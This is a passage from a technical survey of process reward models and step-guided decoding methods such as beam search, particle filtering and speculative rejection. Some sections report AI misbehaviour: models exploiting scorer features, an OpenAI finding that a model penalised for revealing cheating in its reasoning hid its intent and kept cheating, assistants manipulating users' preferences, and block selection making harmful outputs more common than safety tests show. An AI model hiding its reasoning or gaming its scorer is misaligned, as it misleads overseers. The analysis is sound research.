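One reason for the similarity is that the outcome reward model had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results. They briefly tried choosing each step as the model wrote it, but this increased final-answer errors by 1–2%.

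### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the harder MATH benchmark in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters labelled a step positive if it was correct and advanced the solution, neutral if it was correct but didn't advance it, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but saw no worked solution, and in most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step.

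An early phase of the labelling showed that a step can be correct without making much progress. Raters judged several candidate steps at a time, and the solution then continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but hardly advanced the solution.

The process reward model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If every step has probability 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36, so the product slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference.

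In the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose one solution per problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of them. At every N, it chose correct solutions more often than the outcome reward model or majority voting did, and its lead grew with N. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as N grew, a sign of over-optimisation, but the process reward model did not.

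In these experiments, the researchers used the process reward model only to rank finished solutions, not to guide or train the model that wrote them. The 78.2% therefore measures best-of-N with a better scorer, although people often cite the paper in support of feedback during generation.

The main comparison was also uneven because the outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while PRM800K consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which they produced using the large process reward model instead of human raters. Step labels gave better best-of-500 results than outcome labels at every dataset size, up to 200 solutions per problem.

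According to "Let's Verify Step by Step", step labels work better than whole-solution labels because they also identify the first mistake in a wrong solution. For a correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information. Step labels help most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and a label of "wrong" adds little.

The smaller experiments also suggest why Uesato and colleagues saw almost no difference between process and outcome supervision. A small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and process supervision did better only with more data. The large reward models ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 samples per question, process supervision reached 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

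### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels estimated by random sampling, a Monte Carlo method. For each prefix of a solution, a model writes eight continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, which estimates value. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is closer to possibility.

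The hard label counts a prefix as good if any continuation succeeds, so it often accepts weak prefixes. If the model succeeds from a prefix only one time in ten, at least one of eight continuations still succeeds 57% of the time. The soft label, the fraction of continuations that succeed, separates such a prefix from a good one, but it is noisy. With eight continuations and a true value of 50%, its standard error is 18 percentage points. Progress is noisier still because it is the difference between two estimates. Measuring a ten-point change with a standard error of five points would take about 200 continuations per prefix.

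For a ten-step solution, the method needs continuations from nine prefixes, since the tenth step completes the solution. The continuations from the first prefix have nine steps each, those from the second have eight, and so on, for a total of 45 steps. With eight continuations each, labelling one solution requires

8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 generated steps

or as much writing as 36 complete solutions. The cost grows with roughly the square of the length, so a hundred-step solution would require 39,600 steps, the equivalent of 396 complete solutions.

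Wang and colleagues trained their main process reward model on hard labels, which fitted more easily into a standard language-model training pipeline. It ranked 256 finished solutions better than an outcome reward model did. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy was 44.5% using the process reward model and 40.4% using the outcome reward model. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, the figures were 47.0% and 45.3%. They also trained Mistral-7B using the process reward model's scores as rewards after each step, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with a single reward at the end from an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

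### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues (2024) reward each step according to its progress, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

advantage of a step = value after the step − value before the step

A step in an unfinished output can be scored by its advantage, which is how much it changes the expected final score when a reference model completes the output. Some methods estimate advantages from sampled continuations, fit a reward model to the estimates and use it to train the language model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the exact advantages of any reference model are valid step rewards, because the best model under them is also the best under the true final score. Using the expected final scores themselves as step rewards can fail.

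The advantages along a solution add up to its final score minus the value at the start, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. Adding the values themselves instead also gives a solution credit for passing through prefixes that looked promising.

Suppose a task has two steps and the reference model averages a final score of 0.5. With opening A, it averages 0.4, although the best continuation scores 1. With opening B, every continuation scores 0.8.

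| | Value after step 1 | Final score | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A, best continuation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Opening B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Adding values favours B, while adding advantages correctly favours A. However, A's first step has an advantage of −0.1, so a system that keeps the candidate step with the most progress would choose B. The theorem concerns the total reward over a whole solution and does not imply that each advantage is a good guide to the next step.

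### Step scores from outcome labels

An outcome reward model can score a prefix without generating extra continuations. If it learns to predict from every prefix whether the final answer will be correct, as the GSM8K verifier did, its score after a given step estimates the chance of a correct answer. Each training solution gives only one noisy label per prefix, but the model can learn from many similar prefixes. *AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps by how much this estimate changes from one step to the next. It marks the first large drop as the first error and trains a process reward model on these labels.

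Another method uses a language model's own probabilities as scores. As *BioPRM* (2026) notes, Yuan and colleagues (2024) showed that a suitably defined outcome reward also implies step rewards. The definition compares a trained model π with the original model p:

score(y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / p(y | x) )

An output can be scored as β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the trained model gives the output, divided by the probability the original model gives it. Training on outcome labels raises this score for good outputs and lowers it for bad ones. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the terms within a step add up to that step's score. If the trained model gives a step probability 0.06 and the original gives it 0.02, the step's score is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β. This method avoids sampling continuations, but its scores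 are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues point out that such a log ratio corresponds to a more complex combination of values and rewards.

### Judges that write out a critique

A language model can also check a solution step by step and explain its verdicts before giving a score. Such a model is often called a critic, and it may need no special training. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that existing process reward models usually generalised poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than prompted critics.

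Training can make a judge better at assessing the steps of a solution without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge writes out its reasoning about a solution and receives a reward only if its verdict on the outcome is correct. Critiques that assess the steps accurately tend to lead to correct verdicts, so rewarding correct verdicts also improves the judge's assessment of steps.

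For some kinds of output, a program can check part of each step exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model build programs from predefined operations and checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This check needs no step labels, and persuasive wording cannot affect it, but an operation with the right types may still be wrong for the task.

### Can outcome labels teach as much as step labels?

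Many of these methods obtain step scores from outcome labels and may lose information by doing so. Jia and colleagues study a learner that receives a fixed set of recorded solutions, each labeled only with its total reward. The learner fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to the observed total. It can then use these estimates to evaluate a different model.

Errors in the estimated step rewards may cancel. If the reward is too high at one step and too low by the same amount at the next, the total is right for a recorded solution but may be wrong for a new one. This risk is smaller when different solutions pass through the same situation. Suppose opening steps A and B both lead to a situation where the model can choose C or D. If the estimated totals are right for all four combinations, A and B must have the same error, and C and D must each have the opposite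 error. The estimated total is then right for every model, even if the individual step rewards are wrong.

In general, with H steps and n recorded solutions, the error in a model's estimated average reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C_step / n)

leaving out a factor for the number of candidate reward models. C_step is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded data contain it. Learning from step labels depends on the same ratio, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from, except for factors that grow as a power of H. Those factors can be large. In this bound, ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as many solutions.

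The result would be reassuring if C_step were small. Suppose a task has ten choices between two options, the data contain each option half the time, and the new model always picks the first. If the situation depends only on the number of choices already made, C_step is 2, even though the new model produces its complete sequence 1,024 times as often as that sequence appears in the data.

For a language model, however, the situation at each token is the entire prefix, so different prefixes never lead to the same situation, and C_step in the example rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole outputs. A scorer may learn to treat similar prefixes alike, but this does not reduce C_step. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that outcome labels are enough for long outputs.

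Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses which solutions to try next. They again find that outcome rewards are nearly as informative as step rewards when a related coverage measure is small. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with only the total reward, where d is the number of unknown parameters in the reward. The reward at each step has a simple form that the learner can exploit, but adding the rewards together can hide it.

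The experiments by Lightman and colleagues fit this theory. Step labels did better on the same solutions, but the theorem allows for large powers of H, so it does not rule out such an advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms, but their theorem does not establish this for language models.

### The oversight argument for judging steps

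Outcome labels would not help where nobody can judge the outcome, even if they were as informative as labels on each step. A person who cannot tell whether a long argument reaches a true conclusion may still be able to check each step. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise.

Process feedback can also reduce the incentive to manipulate the measure of success. If an assistant is rewarded for the user's overall satisfaction, training may favour changing what the user wants into something easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, an action earns no extra reward for changing the user's preferences later. Lightman and colleagues report that process supervision also improved performance in mathematics, so developers need not give up accuracy to use it.

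These arguments apply to scores based on a person's judgement of the step itself, but not to Monte Carlo labels, which come from sampled continuations and depend entirely on final results. If manipulation leads to a highly rated result, a Monte Carlo label will mark the manipulative step as good. The term "process reward model" covers both kinds of scorer, so you can't tell from the name whether anyone checked the reasoning.

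Steps can be harder for people to judge than results. People can measure a computer chip's area and power consumption, but judging every decision in its layout requires expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues accept that people will need to understand such tasks better, perhaps with help from AI, for process feedback to compete with outcome feedback.

A convincing wrong step may also score higher than a correct one. In one problem in the Lightman study, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The generated solution gave five ways for the bags to end up with their original colours, one for each colour Alice could move. There are ten, because Bob can return either of his two balls of that colour. The process reward model did not detect the error. Choosing the highest-scoring of several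 candidate steps favours such errors, as best-of-N does among finished outputs.

Training a model on step scores increases the risk that high scores won't reflect good reasoning, because the model can learn which features the scorer rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process reward models can exploit such features without reasoning any better.

Training may also make the written reasoning less informative. Uesato and colleagues caution that the reasoning need not represent the computation that produces the answer. Rewarding good-looking steps could then change the text without changing the underlying behaviour. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a related effect when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to hide its intent and continued cheating. Their scorer looked for signs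 of misbehaviour, not mathematical errors, so the result does not show how often ordinary step scores cause this. A system that only filters outputs with a fixed scorer avoids this particular risk because the model does not learn from the scores.

### Step scorers for agents that use tools

The work of agents that call external software is harder to score than mathematical solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

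*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well scorers can judge such actions. Each of the 984 cases contains the interaction so far, descriptions of the available tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The scorer must pick the correct action, so guessing would succeed half the time.

The cases came from four existing benchmarks and were built in two ways. In some, an agent followed a known correct sequence partway and then proposed a different action. In others, the agent worked freely until it failed, and a language model identified the first error and suggested a correction. Because a different action can also be valid, three language models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. In a sample of 100 verified cases, their verdicts matched human judgement 96% of the time.

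Many of the open-weight language models and the process reward models for mathematics or web browsing did not score much above 55%, barely better than guessing. Commercial models did much better, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, had also voted on which cases to keep, which probably raised their scores.

Li and colleagues trained three specialised scorers from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and all three clearly outperformed the general process reward models. On cases outside the training distribution, performance fell by 20.4% and 13.6% for the two scorers trained on labelled examples alone. The third, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, improved on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

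Choosing between two actions is also easier than much of what a guided agent has to do. Even a correct ranking does not show when every available action is bad, so the agent needs a score that does.

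## Procedures that use scores while the output is being written

A system can act on a prefix's score by changing the probabilities of the next token, by choosing among several continuations, or by abandoning the prefix. The main procedures differ in how much text the model writes between scores, how many prefixes the system keeps each round, and whether it extends each kept prefix in more than one way.

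### Reweighting each next token

The finest-grained procedure generates a single output and uses scores to adjust the choice of every token. The system multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by an estimate of how good the finished output will be if that token is added, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples the next token from them.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this to give text a chosen attribute, such as formality. Their predictor reads unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. By Bayes' rule,

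p(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ p(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix and token)

Suppose the model gives token A probability 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the finished text would be formal 20% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The system multiplies these to get 0.18 for A and 0.09 for B, then rescales the products to sum to 1, so it draws A 67% of the time and B 33%. The method needs access only to the model's token probabilities, and it can combine predictors for several attributes. Yang and Klein report gains in completing couplets, controlling topics and making translations more formal.

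With an exact predictor, every output has the attribute, and the outputs keep the relative frequencies they had in the original model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) generalize this rule in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. A system can draw outputs in proportion to p(y) × τ(y), where τ is any non-negative weight on complete outputs, by multiplying each token's probability by the average of τ over the model's completions after that token. Setting τ to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure gives Yang and Klein's rule. Setting τ to exp(s(y)/β) gives the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches as the number of samples grows. A learned predictor only approximates these averages, and its errors can build up over a long output.

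*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) weights each token by exp(λ × V), where V is the expected final score after that token and λ sets the strength of control. This rule is optimal for an objective that rewards and penalises each token choice separately, but it can differ from the best rule for whole outputs. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with opening A or opening B. After A, 40% of completions score 1 and the rest score 0. After B, every completion scores 0.8. With λ = 10, controlled decoding begins with A only 2% of the time, because A's average score is lower. The exact rule for whole outputs, with β = 0.1, averages exp(10 × score) over the completions instead. It begins with A 75% of the time and then almost always produces a completion that scores 1.

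Mudgal and colleagues trained their scorers in two ways. The first follows Yang and Klein and trains the scorer to predict the finished sample's score from each prefix. The second trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token later, which allows training on outputs that the language model did not write. When the score was the length of the reply, the first method's predictions were much noisier than the second's.

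### Choosing the best of several blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorers to choose blocks of text. In block-by-block best-of-k, the model writes k continuations of a fixed length, the scorer rates each resulting prefix, and the system appends the best block. It repeats this until the output ends. The model writes about as much text as in best-of-k on whole outputs, but the user can start reading after the first block.

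When the score was reply length, which is easy to measure exactly, choosing among six candidates per block produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on whole replies. When a larger language model judged helpfulness and harmlessness, block selection clearly beat token reweighting but did not match ordinary best-of-k at the same KL divergence. One possible reason is that the prefix scorers were weaker than the reward model. On pairs of complete replies in the test set, they matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

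Shorter blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and divergence. The longest blocks tested had 32 tokens, because much longer blocks would lose the efficiency gain over best-of-k.

A developer can change the scoring at any time, which is an advantage over retraining the model. Selecting for helpfulness alone made replies longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty. The penalty kept the length steady but reduced the gain in helpfulness. Their scorers also worked with larger models from the same family without further training.

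### How far repeated selection can reach

In block-by-block selection, the N-fold limit on best-of-N applies to each block separately. Given the prefix, best-of-4 makes any particular next block at most four times as likely. Since the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, the limits multiply. With ten blocks, an output can become up to

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

times as likely. Best-of-4 on whole outputs writes the same number of tokens and has a ceiling of 4.

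An output approaches the higher ceiling only if the scorer ranks its block first every time and each block is rare. If a top-ranked block has probability b, at least one of four candidates matches it with probability 1 − (1 − b)⁴. For an output with ten such blocks, this gives:

| Probability of each block | Single sample | Best-of-4 on whole outputs | Best-of-4 at each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 52% |
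| 0.25 | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 4 in 10²⁰ | 9 in 10¹⁵ |

In the first row, best-of-N on whole outputs would need about 760 samples to match block selection with four candidates per block. In the last row, block selection makes the output about 900,000 times as likely, but it still never appears in practice. Block selection therefore helps most when the output is a rare combination of fairly common blocks, as correct solutions to long problems often are.

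The KL divergence grows in the same way. Beirami and colleagues prove that, for any prefix scorer, the divergence of block-by-block selection is at most the average number of blocks times the formula for a single selection. For best-of-4, that formula gives 0.64 nats, so the limit for ten blocks is 6.4 nats. Best-of-N on whole outputs reaches the same limit at about 1,600 samples.

Choosing among samples block by block can also make harmful outputs much more common. For a harmful output that the model writes once in a million samples, the ceiling for best-of-4 over ten blocks is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The second row of the table could describe such an output. In each of the ten blocks, the model takes the turn that leads to this output a quarter of the time. A scorer that prefers that turn in every block raises the output's frequency from one in a million to about one in 45.

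The scorer must make ten errors for this to happen, but they need not be independent. A scorer that rates a confident tone highly, for example, may select the more confident block every time. Safety tests on single samples, or even on best-of-4, would probably miss an output that becomes common only under block selection.

### Beam search and the family it belongs to

Unlike block-by-block selection, which keeps one prefix, beam search keeps several, so a promising alternative can survive a round in which it does not score highest. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* describes a general form of beam search over reasoning steps. In each round, a process reward model scores N candidates, the system keeps the w best, and the language model writes N/w next steps from each. At the end, the reward model ranks the finished solutions. Zhou and colleagues tested a version with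 N = 10 and w = 5.

Here w is the beam width, although Hugging Face uses that term for the number of continuations per kept prefix. Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that other procedures are special cases of this one. If w equals N, each prefix gets one continuation and the system drops nothing before the end, so the procedure is best-of-N. If w is 1, the system keeps only the best step each time, as in block-by-block selection.

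A count of expected copies gives the reach of the whole family. Among N first steps, the expected number that match a given output's first step is N times the probability of that step. Each match that survives gets N/w continuations, so every later step multiplies the expected number of copies by at most N/w times that step's probability. After T steps, the chance of returning output y is therefore at most

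N × (N/w)^(T−1) × p(y)

With 16 candidates and ten steps, every member of the family writes 160 steps:

| Beam width w | Continuations per kept prefix | Largest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (best-of-16) | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 4 | about 4 million |
| 1 (greedy step selection) | 16 | about 1 trillion |

A narrower beam can search deeper but depends more on each score. Suppose only one of eight candidate steps can still lead to the right answer, and each of the other seven has an independent 10% chance of outscoring it. With a width of one, the system loses the good step if any of the seven outscores it, which happens 52% of the time. With a width of four, at least four must outscore it, which happens 0.3% of the time. Joo and Klabjan prove a general result of this kind and stress that a wider beam reduces the risk of losing the good step but doesn't eliminate it.

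The protection is weaker when candidates are similar, because a scorer that overrates one is then likely to overrate the others. Hugging Face found that a single highly scored step could take over the search, so that all remaining candidates descended from it. Its remedy, Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), splits the budget into w separate searches. Each search generates N/w candidates per step and keeps the best one, so candidates from one search can't displace those from another. The likelihood ratio has the same maximum as in beam search with width w.

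Joo and Klabjan instead keep one search and subtract a penalty for similarity when choosing which prefixes survive. For a set of kept prefixes, their rule maximises

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each prefix with itself)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. Suppose the system has to keep two of three prefixes, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly identical, and the third is completely different from both. With B = 0.2, the first two together get 1.78 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.38, while the first and third get 1.70 − 0.2 × √2 = 1.42. The rule keeps the first and third. The penalty equals the largest total error the scorer could make on the kept set if it gives similar errors to similar prefixes and B bounds their overall size. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary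 step-guided search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In beam search, a dropped prefix is gone. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every prefix it has created and can return to any of them. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from the request, the system follows a path through the existing tree until it reaches a prefix worth extending.
2. The model writes one or more next steps from that prefix.
3. The system estimates their value with a scorer, or by completing the output and scoring the result.
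4. It adds this estimate to the running average of every prefix along the path.

A common rule for the first stage picks the step with the highest value of

average score + c × √( ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this step )

The second term, weighted by c, favours steps the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has tried step A ten times with an average score of 0.6 and step B twice with an average of 0.5. With c = 0.5, A gets 0.85 and B gets 1.06, so the search tries B next. If B keeps scoring lower, the search returns to A as B's bonus shrinks.

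Tree search can therefore correct an early misjudgement, which beam search cannot do after dropping a prefix. However, it requires a lot of computation for language models. Trying a move in a board game takes almost no computation, whereas Joo and Klabjan note that each expansion in a language model requires generating open-ended text. Each round also depends on the averages from earlier rounds, which limits how much the system can run in parallel. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their method to a single block of look-ahead because deeper search would take too much computation.

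### Stopping weak samples early

Speculative rejection drops unpromising samples but never creates new branches from those it keeps. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, designed it around the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. The processor stores intermediate results for every token in every sample, so memory use grows as the samples get longer. In ordinary best-of-N, N must be small enough for the finished samples to fit, which leaves much of the memory empty at the start.

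Speculative rejection starts with far more samples than the processor has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished samples, and the system stops a fixed share with the lowest scores. The others continue until memory fills again. At the end, the system returns the complete output with the highest score.

Suppose the system starts 1,024 samples of ten blocks each and drops the lower-scoring half after each of the first four blocks. It writes 2,304 blocks, compared with 10,240 for best-of-1,024. It never stores more than 1,024 blocks at once, about as many as 100 finished outputs contain.

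Stopping low-scoring answers early works if early scores predict final ones. In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a request for help with hacking a bank account and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Stopping every answer whose early score was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. But that cutoff isn't available during generation, so a real system may drop the eventual winner. Reward models are also normally trained on complete answers, so they may score answers that begin slowly inaccurately.

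Sun and colleagues estimate that, on a set of general instructions, best-of-N would need 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in about the same time. The comparison uses the reward model's own score, so it measures how efficiently the method finds answers that the model scores highly.

Speculative rejection never branches the samples it keeps, so the output it returns is always one of the original samples. It therefore has the same upper limit as best-of-N, with N equal to the number of samples it starts. It reduces the compute needed for a large N but cannot reach the much rarer outputs, wanted or unwanted, that branching can.

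### Particle filtering

Particle filtering also works on N prefixes, called particles, but selects at random which ones continue. In each round, the model adds one step to every prefix and the scorer rates the results. The system then draws N prefixes with replacement, favoring those with higher scores, so a strong prefix may be drawn several times and a weak one not at all.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, adapted this long-established statistical method to reasoning with a process reward model. In the textbook version, the chance of drawing a prefix is proportional to its weight. Their formula uses the exponential of the weight instead. If the weights are the raw scores of four prefixes, the rules compare as follows:

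| Score of the prefix | Copies in beam search, width 2 | Average copies, proportional to score | Average copies, proportional to exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Under the proportional rule, the third prefix survives the round 48% of the time, and the best prefix is dropped 9% of the time. Beam search would always keep the best prefix.

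To justify the method, Puri and colleagues treat each step's score r as the probability that the step is acceptable, and ask which outputs the model would write if every step turned out to be acceptable. The answer is the distribution proportional to

p(y) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

With many particles, proportional resampling approximates this distribution. Resampling in proportion to exp(rₜ) at each step instead targets p(y) × exp(r₁ + … + r_T). If the scores estimate the value of each prefix, adding them up favours outputs that look promising along the way, which is also the drawback of using values as step rewards.

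The researchers also tested ways to score a prefix with several steps. They tried the product of the step scores, the lowest score and the last score, but got the best results by giving the scorer the whole prefix as a single text and using the one score it returned.

### Maximising the score or sampling in proportion to it

Block selection, beam search and speculative rejection search for the output with the highest score. Token reweighting and particle filtering sample continuations at random, favoring those with higher scores. Puri and colleagues argue that sampling tolerates scoring errors better than search does. A small error can make a completely different output the most likely one, but it changes most of the other probabilities only slightly.

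Suppose 99 of 100 candidate prefixes are good and score 0.9, and the last is useless but scores 1.0. A rule that keeps the highest score always picks the useless prefix. Sampling in proportion to the score picks it about 1% of the time.

With an accurate scorer, the same caution is a disadvantage. If one good prefix scores 0.9 and 99 useless ones score 0.1, the maximising rule always picks the good one, whereas a single proportional draw picks it 8% of the time. Repeated rounds reduce this gap. With many particles whose descendants keep the same scores, the good prefix's share grows from 8% after one round to 45% after two and 88% after three. Sampling therefore relies on scores from several rounds, while greedy selection can make an irreversible choice based on one score. But persistent scoring errors also accumulate, so the share of the useless prefix in the first example would grow from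 1% to about 3% over ten rounds.

Sampling can achieve a higher final score than greedy selection even when the scorer makes no errors. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this can happen because the value of a prefix is an average over its completions. In the earlier example with two openings, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.8, so greedy selection chooses B and finishes with 0.8. A system that samples in proportion to the model's probability times the value chooses A a third of the time, and after A it chooses only completions that score 1, so its average final score is 0.87.

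Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N, score-weighted voting and DVTS, using a budget of 64 generated solutions per problem. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was:

| Model | Single greedy answer | Best-of-64 | Weighted voting | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
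| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering did best with every model, though by only about two points with the specialised mathematics models. It also did best on the thirty problems of AIME 2024, but led DVTS by only one or two problems. With a budget of 8, particle filtering matched DVTS with a budget of 32 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 128 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

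These results are consistent with the argument for sampling but do not isolate its effect. The comparison omits ordinary beam search, partly because Hugging Face had found DVTS better at budgets above 16. Puri and colleagues compared reward models and ways of scoring a prefix on 100 of the MATH500 problems, and the choices that did best there may have favoured their method in the full test. A cleaner test would keep the scorer, its input and the number of prefixes fixed, and change only whether the system picks the highest-scoring prefixes or samples prefixes using their scores.

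### Scorer calls, memory and waiting

Equal numbers of generated tokens can hide large differences in cost. Suppose an output has ten steps of 50 tokens:

| Procedure | Tokens written | Scorer calls | Times generation waits for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Beam search or particle filtering, 16 candidates | 8,000 | 160 | 9 |
| Speculative rejection, 16 samples halved after each of the first four steps | 1,800 | 30 | 4 |
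| Token reweighting | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The scorer can be larger than the model it guides. In the experiments by Puri and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the steps of a 1-billion-parameter model, so scoring could easily take more compute than generating the text. Their budget of 64 counts only the generated solutions, not the scoring. In the table, token reweighting needs one call per token because Mudgal and colleagues' scorer returns values for all possible next tokens at once. A scorer that can't do this would need a separate evaluation for each candidate token.

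Scoring an output repeatedly also takes more computation if the scorer starts from the beginning each time. For a 500-token output scored every 50 tokens, the scorer processes 50 tokens after the first step, 100 after the second and 500 after the last, for a total of 2,750, compared with 500 if it scores only the finished output. Storing the scorer's intermediate results avoids most of this work but takes up memory. The same applies to the model that writes the text. According to Puri and colleagues, particle filtering needs no more generation work than N complete answers if the system stores and reuses the computation for shared prefixes.

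In beam search and particle filtering, no prefix can continue until the system has compared all of them, so each round takes as long as its slowest step plus the time for scoring. Samples in best-of-N do not have to wait for one another in this way. DVTS requires less coordination because each of its searches can proceed at its own pace. Running several small particle filters side by side has the same advantage. In a test on 100 problems, Puri and colleagues found that groups of 16 particles made better use of the budget overall than one large filter.

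## What step-by-step feedback saves and how its errors accumulate

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a task in which the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros and the model generates each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. It compares a checker of whole strings with a perfect prefix checker, which rejects a bit as soon as no acceptable string can follow. A complete string is correct with probability 1/2^D, so filtering whole strings takes 2^D × D token draws on average. With the prefix checker, the model redraws each rejected bit and needs two draws per bit on average, or 2D in total.

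| Length D | Filtering whole strings | Checking each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 draws | 10 draws |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20 |
| 20 | about 21 million | 40 |
| 40 | about 44 trillion | 80 |

### Per-step coverage

Rohatgi and colleagues generalise this comparison. The computation needed to filter whole outputs grows in proportion to the sequence-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all complete outputs, of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the model. The per-step coefficient is the same kind of ratio for a single next step, given the prefix. If the prefix scores are exact, step-by-step sampling needs a number of draws roughly proportional to the per-step coefficient times the number of steps.

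In the coin-flip task, the sequence-level coefficient is 2^D and the per-step coefficient is 2. In the ten-step example, where the model gets each step right 80% of the time, they are 9.3 and 1.25. With a hundred steps, the sequence-level coefficient rises to about five billion, while the per-step coefficient stays at 1.25.

Guidance saves much less when all the difficulty lies in one step. If a proof depends on a single idea that the model proposes once in a million attempts, both coefficients are about a million. A prefix checker then saves only the work of finishing the failed attempts.

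### Why final scores alone cannot avoid the cost

Using final scores more cleverly would not close the gap in general. Suppose exactly one string of 20 bits is acceptable, nobody knows which, and a checker can test only complete strings. Each rejection rules out one string, so any procedure has to test about half of the million possible strings on average. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that, for this reason, sampling from the target distribution can be computationally intractable when only complete outputs are scored.

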